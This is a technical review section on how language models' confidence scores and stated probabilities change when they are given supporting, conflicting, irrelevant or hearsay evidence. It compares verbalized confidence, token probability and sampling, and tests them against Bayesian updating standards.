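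| Irrelevant | The passage from another question in the same dataset | A flat tyre changes shape | Irrelevance |
| Coincidental | The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | A conversation brought mitochondria to mind | Little support, so little change |

For GSM8K, coincidental evidence has faulty working and a correct final answer.

The test of evidence power uses pairs of passages written for SciQ, which all contain the correct answer but differ in quality. One pair contrasts an authoritative source with an anonymous post or a private individual. The others contrast detailed with general evidence, recent with old findings, and controlled experiments with eyewitness reports.

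Kim and colleagues created the conflicting passages by telling GPT-4 to revise or negate each sentence with "incorrect information yet relevant information". They acknowledge that some of these passages are incompatible with the correct answer, while others only make it harder to find.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) and GPT-4o (May 2024). For verbalized confidence, the model gave an answer and a probability in one reply. A separate prompt asked for the answer alone, and from the replies the researchers measured the answer's token probability and the share of repeated samples that gave the most common answer. The three measures therefore score partly different answers, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that the way researchers compare the measures can change which one looks better.

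A larger problem with the design is that the assumptions concern one fixed hypothesis, but the experiment records confidence in whatever answer the model currently gives. In the chloroplast example, the model switches its answer to "chloroplasts" and states 0.8, which doesn't measure how far its confidence in mitochondria fell. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) instead examines how models update their credence in propositions.

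### How the three measures responded

These averages cover both models and all three datasets. Accuracy is in brackets, and it differs slightly between columns because the answers differ.

| Evidence beside the question | Verbalized confidence | Token probability | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.59) | 0.74 (0.60) |
| Golden | 0.96 (0.92) | 0.86 (0.92) | 0.96 (0.93) |
| Contradictory | 0.95 (0.89) | 0.83 (0.88) | 0.93 (0.89) |
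| Incomplete | 0.93 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.82) | 0.91 (0.82) |
| Coincidental | 0.88 (0.85) | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.91 (0.86) |
| Conflicting | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.81 (0.52) |
| Irrelevant | 0.80 (0.52) | 0.53 (0.51) | 0.71 (0.53) |

(Averages by arithmetic from the published results.)

Golden evidence raised all three confidence measures for both models on every dataset, and accuracy rose too. Verbalized confidence rose least because it started at 0.86 and had little room to increase. In an additional test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the one exception was TriviaQA, where verbalized confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.881 although accuracy rose.

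Adding false sentences to a complete, correct passage had little effect on stated confidence or accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on SciQ, confidence stayed between 0.943 and 0.950 and accuracy between 0.827 and 0.847, whether the researchers added false versions of 30% or 100% of the sentences. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models favour correct information over incorrect. Prior knowledge of many of the answers may have helped the models choose between the two versions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.96 with contradictory evidence and only 0.24 without evidence.

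After coincidental evidence, which offers a lucky guess, token probability rose by 23 points and sampling by 17, almost as much as after golden evidence, which offers a proper explanation. Verbalized confidence rose by only 1 point. However, the lucky guess was always right in this dataset, and accuracy rose by about 26 points. Verbalized confidence is therefore preferable here as a measure of the quality of the reasons, but a score that rises is preferable for predicting correctness.

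### When confidence rose and accuracy fell

Conflicting evidence lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points on average. Stated confidence didn't change, and the other two measures rose by about 7 points. Most of this comes from a single case, GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K:

| GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K | Confidence without evidence | Confidence with conflicting evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.078 → 0.023 |
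| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.738 | 0.098 → 0.028 |
| Sampling | 0.422 | 0.838 | 0.120 → 0.028 |

A likely explanation is that the model had to answer without writing any working. Without the conflicting passage, it had to guess the result of a multi-step calculation, so its samples varied and its token probabilities were low. The passage gave it a finished calculation with wrong numbers, which it could copy. Its samples then agreed closely only because the model copied the same wrong number each time.

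In the other five combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by about 9 points on average. Stated confidence fell by 4 points, token probability by about 1, and sampling-based confidence by almost nothing. So stated confidence usually moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

Kim and colleagues report that conflicting evidence had no significant effect on stated confidence (p = 0.99). Their tests compare six averages, one for each combination of model and dataset, so one large rise can cancel five falls. For GPT-4o alone, they report a significant drop (p = 0.003), but that test uses only three averages.

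Changing the proportion of false sentences gives a clearer picture. These are the results for GPT-4o on GSM8K, with accuracy in brackets:

| Share of sentences replaced | Verbalized confidence | Token probability | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 (0.970) | 0.865 (0.970) | 0.958 (0.969) |
| 30% | 0.870 (0.795) | 0.765 (0.835) | 0.862 (0.882) |
| 50% | 0.855 (0.640) | 0.611 (0.610) | 0.742 (0.685) |
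| 80% | 0.852 (0.270) | 0.421 (0.351) | 0.581 (0.407) |
| 100% | 0.882 (0.165) | 0.372 (0.191) | 0.529 (0.224) |

Token probability fell almost in step with accuracy, its best result in the study. Stated confidence dropped once and then stayed near 0.87 while accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%. The token-probability result did not hold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose token probability was still 0.738 when every sentence had been replaced and accuracy was 3%.

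Gemini 1.5 Flash did the opposite on the same dataset. Conflicting evidence lowered its accuracy and cut its stated confidence from 0.987 to 0.552, but raised its token probability from 0.826 to 0.907 and its sampling score from 0.720 to 0.852. The measure that best reflects misleading evidence therefore depends on the model.

Some of the published calibration figures contain errors. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K without evidence, mean token probability is 0.218 and accuracy is 0.098. ECE can't exceed the sum of the two, 0.316, yet the published value is 0.777. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy avoids relying on the published ECE values, although overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

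### Irrelevant passages and better sources

Irrelevant passages lowered stated confidence and token probability by about 6 points each, and sampling-based confidence by 3. Kim and colleagues count this as a violation of the irrelevance assumption. But the passages also distracted the model and lowered its accuracy by 6 to 8 points, so lower confidence was justified, and the scores partly reflected the loss of accuracy.

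Kim and colleagues report that sampling was the exception, with no significant drop in confidence (p = 0.366), but this result depends on a doubtful number. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA without evidence, they give a sampling confidence of 0.845, an accuracy of 0.945 and an ECE of 0.053. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.100 here. If 0.845 should be 0.945, sampling confidence fell in all six cases and the same test gives p ≈ 0.03.

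The wording of the prompt may also have lowered stated confidence. It asks for the probability that the guess is correct "based on the given evidence". If the evidence is about something else, a low probability is a reasonable reply even when the model knows the answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on SciQ fit this explanation. Irrelevant passages cut its stated confidence from 0.930 to 0.554, while its token probability fell only from 0.900 to 0.864 and its accuracy barely changed (0.65 and 0.66).

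The researchers then tested even less relevant passages, pairing science and trivia questions with passages from GSM8K and mathematics problems with passages from TriviaQA. Confidence and accuracy were closer to their no-evidence values than with passages from the same dataset, but still did not match them. A passage from the same field is more likely to contain a plausible wrong answer, which would explain why it does more harm.

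For the pairs that differ in quality, stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and sampling (p = 0.038) in the two GPT models, but not token probability (p = 0.758). Accuracy did not change significantly for any of the three. Gemini 1.5 Flash shows how stated confidence can follow the apparent quality of a source without following accuracy:

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciQ, stronger / weaker evidence | Verbalized confidence | Accuracy with verbalized confidence | Token probability | Sampling |
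|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | 0.981 / 0.822 | 0.865 / 0.855 | 0.944 / 0.955 | 0.974 / 0.986 |
| Specificity | 0.976 / 0.944 | 0.795 / 0.870 | 0.947 / 0.942 | 0.978 / 0.981 |
| Timeliness | 0.965 / 0.917 | 0.860 / 0.760 | 0.943 / 0.936 | 0.970 / 0.964 |
| Experiment or eyewitness | 0.974 / 0.933 | 0.830 / 0.785 | 0.942 / 0.955 | 0.973 / 0.982 |

Detailed evidence raised stated confidence by 3 points but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The 16-point difference for source credibility is harder to judge because trusting an anonymous post less is sensible in general, but the anonymous posts in this dataset always contain the correct answer. Lower confidence is therefore consistent with the evidence power assumption but does not help predict which answers are correct.

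### Five axioms for retrieved documents

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Soudani and colleagues separate questions on which the model kept its answer from those on which its answer changed. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents and a program adds them to the model's prompt. Their axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Four of the axioms use the question of what Manchester United's stadium is called, with Old Trafford as the correct answer and Wembley Stadium as a wrong one.

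| Axiom | Answer without → with document | The document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Supports Old Trafford | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Wembley → Wembley | Contradicts Wembley | Rise |
| Positively changed | Wembley → Old Trafford | Supports Old Trafford | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Old Trafford → Wembley | Contradicts Wembley | Rise |
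| Neutrally consistent | Same answer both times | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same |

For the neutral case, their example is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with an unrelated document.

The axioms about changed answers assume that a correct answer should always have lower uncertainty than a wrong one. No real measure achieves this for every pair of answers, so some failures are inevitable. The negatively consistent axiom is easier to defend, because a model that keeps answering Wembley after reading that the stadium is Old Trafford should at least become less certain.

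Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty methods, all computed from ten sampled answers. Verbalized confidence and P(True) appear only in their review of earlier work, so the results say nothing about either. The methods were:

- Predictive entropy (PE), which averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers.
- Semantic entropy (SE), which groups the answers by meaning first.
- PE+M and SE+M, which add MARS, a method that gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning.
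- EigV, Deg and ECC, which use no token probabilities and measure how similar the sampled answers are in meaning.

EigV is the easiest to interpret. With ten samples, it is 1 if the answers all mean the same thing and 10 if they all mean completely different things.

The models were Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, and the questions came from Natural Questions (NQ-open), TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. The table shows which axioms Llama2-chat's average uncertainty satisfied:

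| Method | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Wrong answer kept | Right answer lost | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | Mixed on TriviaQA | Yes | No | TriviaQA only | No |
| SE | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| PE+M | Mixed on TriviaQA | Yes | No | TriviaQA only | NQ-open only |
| SE+M | Yes | Yes | No | No | NQ-open and PopQA |
| EigV | Yes | Yes | No | No | PopQA only |
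| ECC | Yes | Yes | No | No | PopQA only |
| Deg | Yes | Yes | No | No | PopQA only |

("Unrelated document" counts as satisfied when the change was not statistically significant.)

The methods satisfied the axioms that require lower uncertainty and mostly failed those that require higher uncertainty. On PopQA, with documents from the BM25 search method, the uncertainty score EigV fell from 1.95 to 1.17 when the model kept a right answer and from 2.45 to 1.34 when it kept a wrong one, so a user watching the score would be reassured in both cases.

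For this comparison, Soudani and colleagues checked the answers against the known correct answer and counted a repeated wrong answer as one that the document contradicted, without checking what the document said. But an ordinary search may return a document that neither supports nor contradicts the answer. The cleanest version of the test uses documents chosen for their relevance. In that version, EigV for wrong answers that the model kept fell from 2.34 to 1.22 on NQ-open and from 2.76 to 1.91 on PopQA, though the PopQA drop was not significant. Another version, in which a classifier judged whether the document contradicted the answer, produced the same failures.

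### Irrelevant documents that make answers more uniform

Soudani and colleagues also gave the models randomly chosen documents. For Mistral-7B on PopQA, average EigV was 4.18 without a document, 1.08 with a relevant one and 1.08 with a random one. On average, an irrelevant document made the sampled answers as uniform as a document containing the answer did.

Part of this drop may come from the prompt. Without a document, the instruction was only to answer the question. With one, the model had to answer in at most ten tokens, using the document or its own knowledge. Short answers leave less room for variation. Testing a random document with the original instruction, or the new instruction with no document, would show how much of the drop comes from the document. The prompt can't explain everything, because predictive entropy for Llama2-chat on TriviaQA rose from 1.14 to 1.42 with random documents.

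For Llama2-chat on PopQA, adding a random document lowered average EigV from 4.25 to 2.28 over all questions, but only from 2.27 to 2.22 over questions where the answer stayed the same. Nearly all of this falsely reassuring drop must therefore come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. None of the five axioms covers that situation, which is probably the most dangerous one for a user.

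Adding search results also often lowered AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank answers, except when the document was chosen for its relevance.

### Correcting the score from outside

The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answer:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × uncertainty

α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, q, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, q, r₂)

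Here r₁ is the answer to question q without the document c, and r₂ is the answer with it. E measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and R measures how well the document supports an answer. The best version gets R from MiniCheck, a separate model that checks claims against a text. The researchers chose k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20 by trying many combinations on 300 questions per dataset.

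If the model keeps an answer that the document fully supports, α is 1 and uncertainty shrinks to 20% of its original value. If the model keeps an answer with no support, α is 0.05 and uncertainty grows by 15%. With the search method Contriever on Llama2-chat, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 67.5 to 75.9 on NQ-open, from 73.4 to 79.8 on TriviaQA and from 63.8 to 72.5 on PopQA.

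It is less successful at making the uncertainty scores satisfy the axioms. For EigV on PopQA, the share of repeated wrong answers whose uncertainty rose went from 6.9% to 24.7%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 73 questions. The gain is small because average EigV for these questions had fallen from 2.09 to 1.27, and the formula's 15% increase brings it back only to 1.47.

The correction also treats an irrelevant document the same as one that contradicts the answer. Neither supports the answer, so R is close to 0 and uncertainty grows by 15% either way, although the neutrally consistent axiom requires no change after an irrelevant document. Soudani and colleagues did not test the corrected scores on that axiom, reasoning that search systems usually return relevant documents. They also chose the four constants both to satisfy the axioms and to raise AUROC, so the improvement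 in both is weak evidence that satisfying the axioms causes better ranking. The results do show that checking the document against the answer provides information that the spread of sampled answers lacks.

### What newer models change

All these models are from 2023 or 2024, and the prompts gave them little or no room to reason. This matters most for GSM8K, where GPT-4o answered only 24% of the problems correctly without evidence. In Xiong and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4 reached 93.6% when it reasoned step by step. A model that can solve a problem is better able to reject a wrong solution, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's extreme rise in confidence is probably a poor guide to how current reasoning models behave.

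The effect of irrelevant text is less general than it first appeared. Irrelevant text lowered stated confidence in the GPT models but slightly raised it in the 2026 experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, who kept the reasoning fixed and did not present the extra text as evidence. Del and colleagues found that stated confidence from reasoning models now separates right from wrong answers fairly well, but they did not give the models misleading passages, so their results don't show that the problem with conflicting evidence has gone away.

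### Partial evidence in multi-step questions

True, relevant evidence can make a model wrongly confident. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, reports that models give confident wrong answers to multi-step questions more often when given one confirmed intermediate fact. For example, if a question asks which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director, a model told who the director is still needs to find the birthplace and the river. Lathkar describes the effect as non-monotonic, meaning that confident errors do not simply decline as evidence accumulates.

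*NeoQA* (2025) found a related error in a test built on generated news events. When only the fact linking two steps was missing, most errors came from models answering as if they had enough evidence, even though they could choose "Unanswerable". This result concerns answers, not confidence scores, but it suggests how the confident errors could arise.

Kim and colleagues found that incomplete evidence raised both average confidence and accuracy. This is compatible with an increase in confident errors. Suppose a model without evidence answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and is confident in 10 of its 70 wrong answers. With partial evidence, it might answer 50 correctly and be confident in 25 of its 50 wrong answers.

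When the researchers removed 80% of the sentences from the evidence, average confidence also sometimes rose while accuracy fell, but which measure rose depended on the model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, stated confidence rose from 0.827 without evidence to 0.872 with the remaining sentences, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.839. Its token-probability and sampling scores both fell slightly. For GPT-4o, stated confidence fell from 0.915 to 0.882 and accuracy fell from 0.944 to 0.925, but token probability rose from 0.837 to 0.858 and the sampling score also rose.

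## Whether probability updates have the right direction and size

Judging the size of an update requires a fixed claim and a standard for how far the evidence should move that claim's probability. Kim and colleagues did not have a fixed claim because their models could change answers. Bayes' rule provides the standard when the strength of the evidence is known.

### The right size for an update

For two competing hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule can be written with logarithms of odds:

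log [P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + log [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The first term on the right is the log-odds before the evidence. The second is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H₁ predicts the evidence than H₂ does. An update has the right size if it adds exactly this amount.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, use a game that makes a convenient example. An opponent chooses A or B in every round. A Type 1 opponent chooses A with probability 0.28, and a Type 2 opponent chooses it with probability 0.63. Suppose both types are equally likely at the start and the opponent plays A. The likelihood ratio is 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, so the odds on Type 2 go from 1 to 2.25 and its probability from 50% to 69%. A model could respond in several ways:

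| New probability of Type 2 | Change in log-odds | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | Wrong direction |
| 60% | +0.41 | Right direction, half the right size |
| 69% | +0.81 | Right size |
| 84% | +1.62 | Right direction, twice the right size |

A second A adds another 0.81 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 84%. If the opponent then plays B, the log-odds drop by 0.67 and the probability falls to 72%. The order of the three moves does not affect the final probability.

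The same evidence changes a probability by very different numbers of percentage points depending on where it starts. An A raises the probability of Type 2 from 50% to 69%, but from 95% only to 97.7%. A rise of 19 points or of about 3 points can be correct, so the average change in points doesn't show whether a model reacts too strongly or too weakly.

### Token probabilities in base models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* applied the log-odds test to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. GPT-4o wrote the test material in ten categories. In the novelists category, a conversation about literature contains the remark "I prefer reading social observers" and then the words "My favourite author is".

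The researchers calculated the observed change in log-odds from the model's probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" with and without the remark. They calculated the expected change from the probability of the remark when it followed each name. Both figures come from the same model, so the test measures whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether Austen readers really prefer social observers.

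The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed changes, here over 6,460 comparisons. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that it rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters. These are some of the results:

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of observed on expected updates | Same direction |
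|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2, large | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

The BCC is a correlation, so it would still be 1 if a model made every update one tenth of the right size. The slope does measure size, and a slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average. Of the two GPT-2 models, the one with the higher BCC has the lower slope. Falcon 3 has a much higher BCC than the small GPT-2 but almost the same slope.

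Every tested model had a slope below 1. Taken at face value, Qwen's slope of 0.482 means that evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. A claim that started at 50% would rise to 75% instead of 91%.

The slope may understate how well the model updates. The expected update depends on the probability of a whole sentence, which varies with its wording as well as its meaning. Random error of this kind in the expected updates flattens the fitted slope even if the model reacts correctly. The researchers found smaller slopes where the evidence sentence was less probable, and they suspect that the under-updating comes from evidence that is much less probable than the names it supports.

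The improvement with model size also depends on the measure. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which scored errors instead of correlation, found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The BCC study tested no chat models and no models above 15 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the systems people talk to.

### Single sentences of known direction

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports the broadest test of stated probabilities. It covers 15 configurations, each a combination of model, settings and access method. The models range from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5.

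The items come from δ-SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote sentences that make a statement about a scene more or less likely. The model reads a short image caption and gives the probability that the statement is true. In separate calls, it reads the same caption with a strengthening or weakening sentence added. Most configurations received 120 pairs of these sentences, and two received 240.

Jhang measures movement as the average of the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one. If a model gives 60% at first, 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one, its movement is (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points. The first answer cancels out, so the movement is always half the gap between the other two.

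In all 15 configurations, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. However, 5.0% to 24.8% of individual sentences moved it in the wrong direction, depending on the configuration. About half to three quarters of these reversals were 10 points or less, which is within the noise for small models. The local copy of Qwen3-8B gave answers that differed by 9.6 points on average when asked the same thing twice, compared with 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol.

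Some reversals may be reasonable, or the label may be wrong. In a check run by the dataset's creators, other people judged about 8.9% of the weakeners to be strengtheners. Jhang checked 20 sentences by hand, agreed with the label on 17 and judged one to have the opposite effect from its label.

In half of the calls with added information, the prompt introduced it with "Here is something else you learned". In the other half it used "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where a reduction of 0.9 points was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B, whose movement rose by 0.6. These are the seven configurations for which the comparison is most detailed:

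| Configuration | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" (arithmetic) | Wrong-way moves, "you learned" → "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | 26.6 | 22.5 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
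| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

Bayes' rule requires a smaller update for hearsay than for the fact itself. Suppose a fact has probability 0.4 if a statement is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Learning the fact raises the statement's probability from 50% to 80%. Suppose instead that a stranger reports the fact with probability 0.8 when it holds and 0.2 when it doesn't. The report then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 if the statement is true, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so the report raises the statement's probability from 50% to only 63%.

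In the 13 configurations, hearsay reduced the movement by a calculated 11% to 37%. Whether that is enough depends on how much one should trust "someone", which the prompts don't specify.

The increase in wrong-way moves is harder to justify. Attributing a fact to a moderately reliable speaker should weaken its effect without reversing it. One item concerned two college football players, and the weakening sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. When Gemma 4 26B received this as a fact, its probability fell from 80% to 0%. When it was told only that someone had said this, its probability rose to 100%. Even if the model rejected the claim as absurd, its probability should have stayed at 80%.

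Jhang suggests that people often write "someone said" to signal doubt, and that models may have learned that association. Discounting the speaker by a fixed proportion also can't explain why the loss was uneven between weakeners and strengtheners. For gpt-6.1-sol, the fall after weakeners shrank from 24.7 to 16.5 points, while the rise after strengtheners shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3. For OLMo-2-7B, nearly all of the loss was in strengtheners, where the rise shrank from 14.4 points to 4.7.

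These results cannot show whether a model under-updates or over-updates, because the dataset's annotators recorded only whether a sentence makes the statement more or less likely, not what the probability should become. The 28.3-point update by gemini-3.8-flash may be better than the 22.0-point update by claude-sonnet-5.5, or it may be an overreaction.

### One estimate, a reasoned estimate or five

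As in the guessing games, a score that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so a strengthening sentence may not change the answer. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are worse because their log-odds are infinite, so no finite amount of evidence could justify moving to or from them.

Jhang therefore compared the direct request for one probability with a request for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model considers it, and used the weighted mean. Fewer answers then fell at or below 5% or at or above 95% in all 15 configurations. The effect on updates differed widely:

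| Configuration | Answers near the ends, one → five | Movement, one → five | Right-way moves, one → five | Wrong-way moves, one → five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% → 4.9% | 20.0 → 6.3 | 55% → 59% | 16% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% → 4.3% | 18.6 → 10.7 | 66% → 66% | 15% → 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% → 4.2% | 17.6 → 15.3 | 75% → 78% | 16% → 21% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 24.0% → 17.5% | 22.0 → 22.5 | 85% → 88% | 8% → 12% |
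| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% → 14.4% | 25.3 → 22.8 | 83% → 87% | 9% → 10% |

When asked for one estimate, OLMo-2-7B didn't change its answer after 29% of the sentences, possibly because rounding hid small updates. When asked for five, it changed its answer after almost every sentence. But the share of sentences that moved the answer in the right direction rose by only 4 percentage points, while the share that moved it in the wrong direction rose by about 24, so the new format mostly replaced unchanged answers with noise. For gpt-6.1-sol, nearly all of the additional movement was in the right direction, so asking for one estimate had probably hidden real updates.

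The result also depends on how the experimenter combines the five numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, the weighted mean moved 2.3 points less than the direct estimate, the plain average moved 5.9 points less, and the estimate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more. The same order held in 14 of the 15 configurations. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, whose weights often did not add up to 1.

An estimate after reasoning received a much smaller test. Jhang asked only gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini to write two to four sentences before giving a probability, on 30 pairs. The AUROC here is the chance that a strengthening sentence raises the probability more than a weakening one does:

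| Format | gpt-4o-mini: movement (arithmetic), AUROC | gpt-4.1-mini: movement (arithmetic), AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 21.6, 0.906 | 20.5, 0.863 |
| One estimate after reasoning | 19.7, 0.919 | 21.2, 0.920 |
| Five weighted estimates | 13.2, 0.855 | 12.0, 0.863 |
| Five estimates without weights | 18.7, 0.907 | 18.3, 0.912 |

(Movement is the average for the two wordings.)

Reasoning slightly improved the separation between the two kinds of sentence but did not consistently make the updates larger. It also lowered the share of answers near the ends of the scale, from 13.3% to 8.7% for gpt-4o-mini and from 18.0% to 10.7% for gpt-4.1-mini. Dropping the weights restored most of the movement lost in the five-estimate format, so assigning weights seems to be the harder part for these models. These results come from only 30 pairs and two older models, so they can guide further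 tests but establish little.

### Comparing answers with an exact posterior

Both the BCC study and Jhang used separate calls to get the probabilities before and after the evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that separate calls can give inconsistent probabilities. They used the Dutch book test, which checks whether bets priced at the model's probabilities can guarantee a loss. For example, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone who buys a bet on each pays 1.10 and always receives 1.00.

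The researchers built such bets from 30 groups of forecasting questions about future events. When each question went into its own chat, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced a guaranteed loss in more than half of the groups. When all the questions in a group were in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single group out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Some of the inconsistency between separate calls therefore reflects the method more than how models handle evidence. Consistency within one chat doesn't prove good updating, since a model can make a new number fit the ones it already wrote.

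To provide an exact standard, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented laboratory problems. A model must use the results of up to six experiments to work out which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the full statistical description of the classes and experiments. The correct posterior, meaning the class probabilities given all the evidence so far, comes from a formula in the simple version and from numerical simulation in the hard version.

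They measure the distance between the correct posterior p and the model's posterior q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h) × log [p(h) / q(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h, and 0 means perfect agreement. In the game with two types of opponent, the correct posterior for Type 2 was 69%. A model that gives 60% has a KL of 0.02, and one that gives 1% has a KL of 2.6. KL is large when a model nearly rules out a hypothesis that is still likely, but it doesn't show whether the model reacted too much or too little.

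Without reasoning, the five open models in the study moved far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein as the most likely but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that a test of direction alone can't detect. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian program.

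With reasoning on, three of these models had a KL close to 0 in the simple version, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B also matched the Bayesian program in its choice of experiments. The models used the right method and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, but they often rechecked correct results for thousands of tokens.

Reasoning alone was not enough in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the problem needed a simulation, but without a way to run code it made up results or used approximations that were too crude. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its KL divergence fell close to 0.

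The researchers also used a game of 20 questions about animals. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in this game, so they built the standard from the model's own judgements of how well each answer fits each animal, much as the BCC study did. Reasoning again brought the models closer to the standard, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

ProteinWorld gives the clearest evidence that a current model can produce updates of the right size, but its prompt states how probable each result is for each class, so the model only has to calculate. A conversation doesn't provide these probabilities. When a user says a city "felt high up", for example, the model isn't told how likely that remark would be for Quito or for Bogotá. In ProteinWorld, the model also receives all the earlier results again at every step, so it can calculate the posterior from scratch instead of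 revising an earlier answer.

### Many rounds of play

In a repeated game, evidence comes one move at a time. Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In the first, two players repeatedly choose A or B for points. The second is a simplified poker with 20 cards. The third is The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word and everyone gives a one-word clue.

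The researchers compared the model's own reports about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, with estimates from a probe of its internal activations. The probe is a separate classifier, not a token probability. The researchers trained it on many finished games to predict the true hidden fact from the activations just before the model chooses its move. Training the probe requires labels for the hidden facts, and the model never outputs the probe's estimate.

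Only some of what the researchers call verbal reports are stated numbers. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which this report counts as a token-probability measure. The model wrote out numbers only when the hidden fact was itself a set of probabilities.

| Hidden fact | How the researchers read the model's report | More accurate |
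|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays A and B | Stated numbers | Probe |
| Strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone (the Nash equilibrium) | Stated numbers | Probe |
| Opponent's card | Token probabilities | Probe |
| Secret word in The Chameleon | Token probabilities | Model's report |
| Identity of the chameleon | Token probabilities | Probe |

The internal estimates were more accurate in four of the five settings. In the other setting, the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and instead compared the activations with the model's internal representations of the candidate words.

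The probe has an advantage over the model's reports because it learns from labelled games. It might also be doing the inference itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. To check, the researchers trained an equally simple classifier on the raw information in the prompt. This classifier did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays each action, which takes little more than counting. It stayed near chance for the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the activations must contain something the model has computed. A fairer comparison would also train a simple correction for the model's reports. If the corrected reports matched the probe, the original reports would contain the same information on a worse scale.

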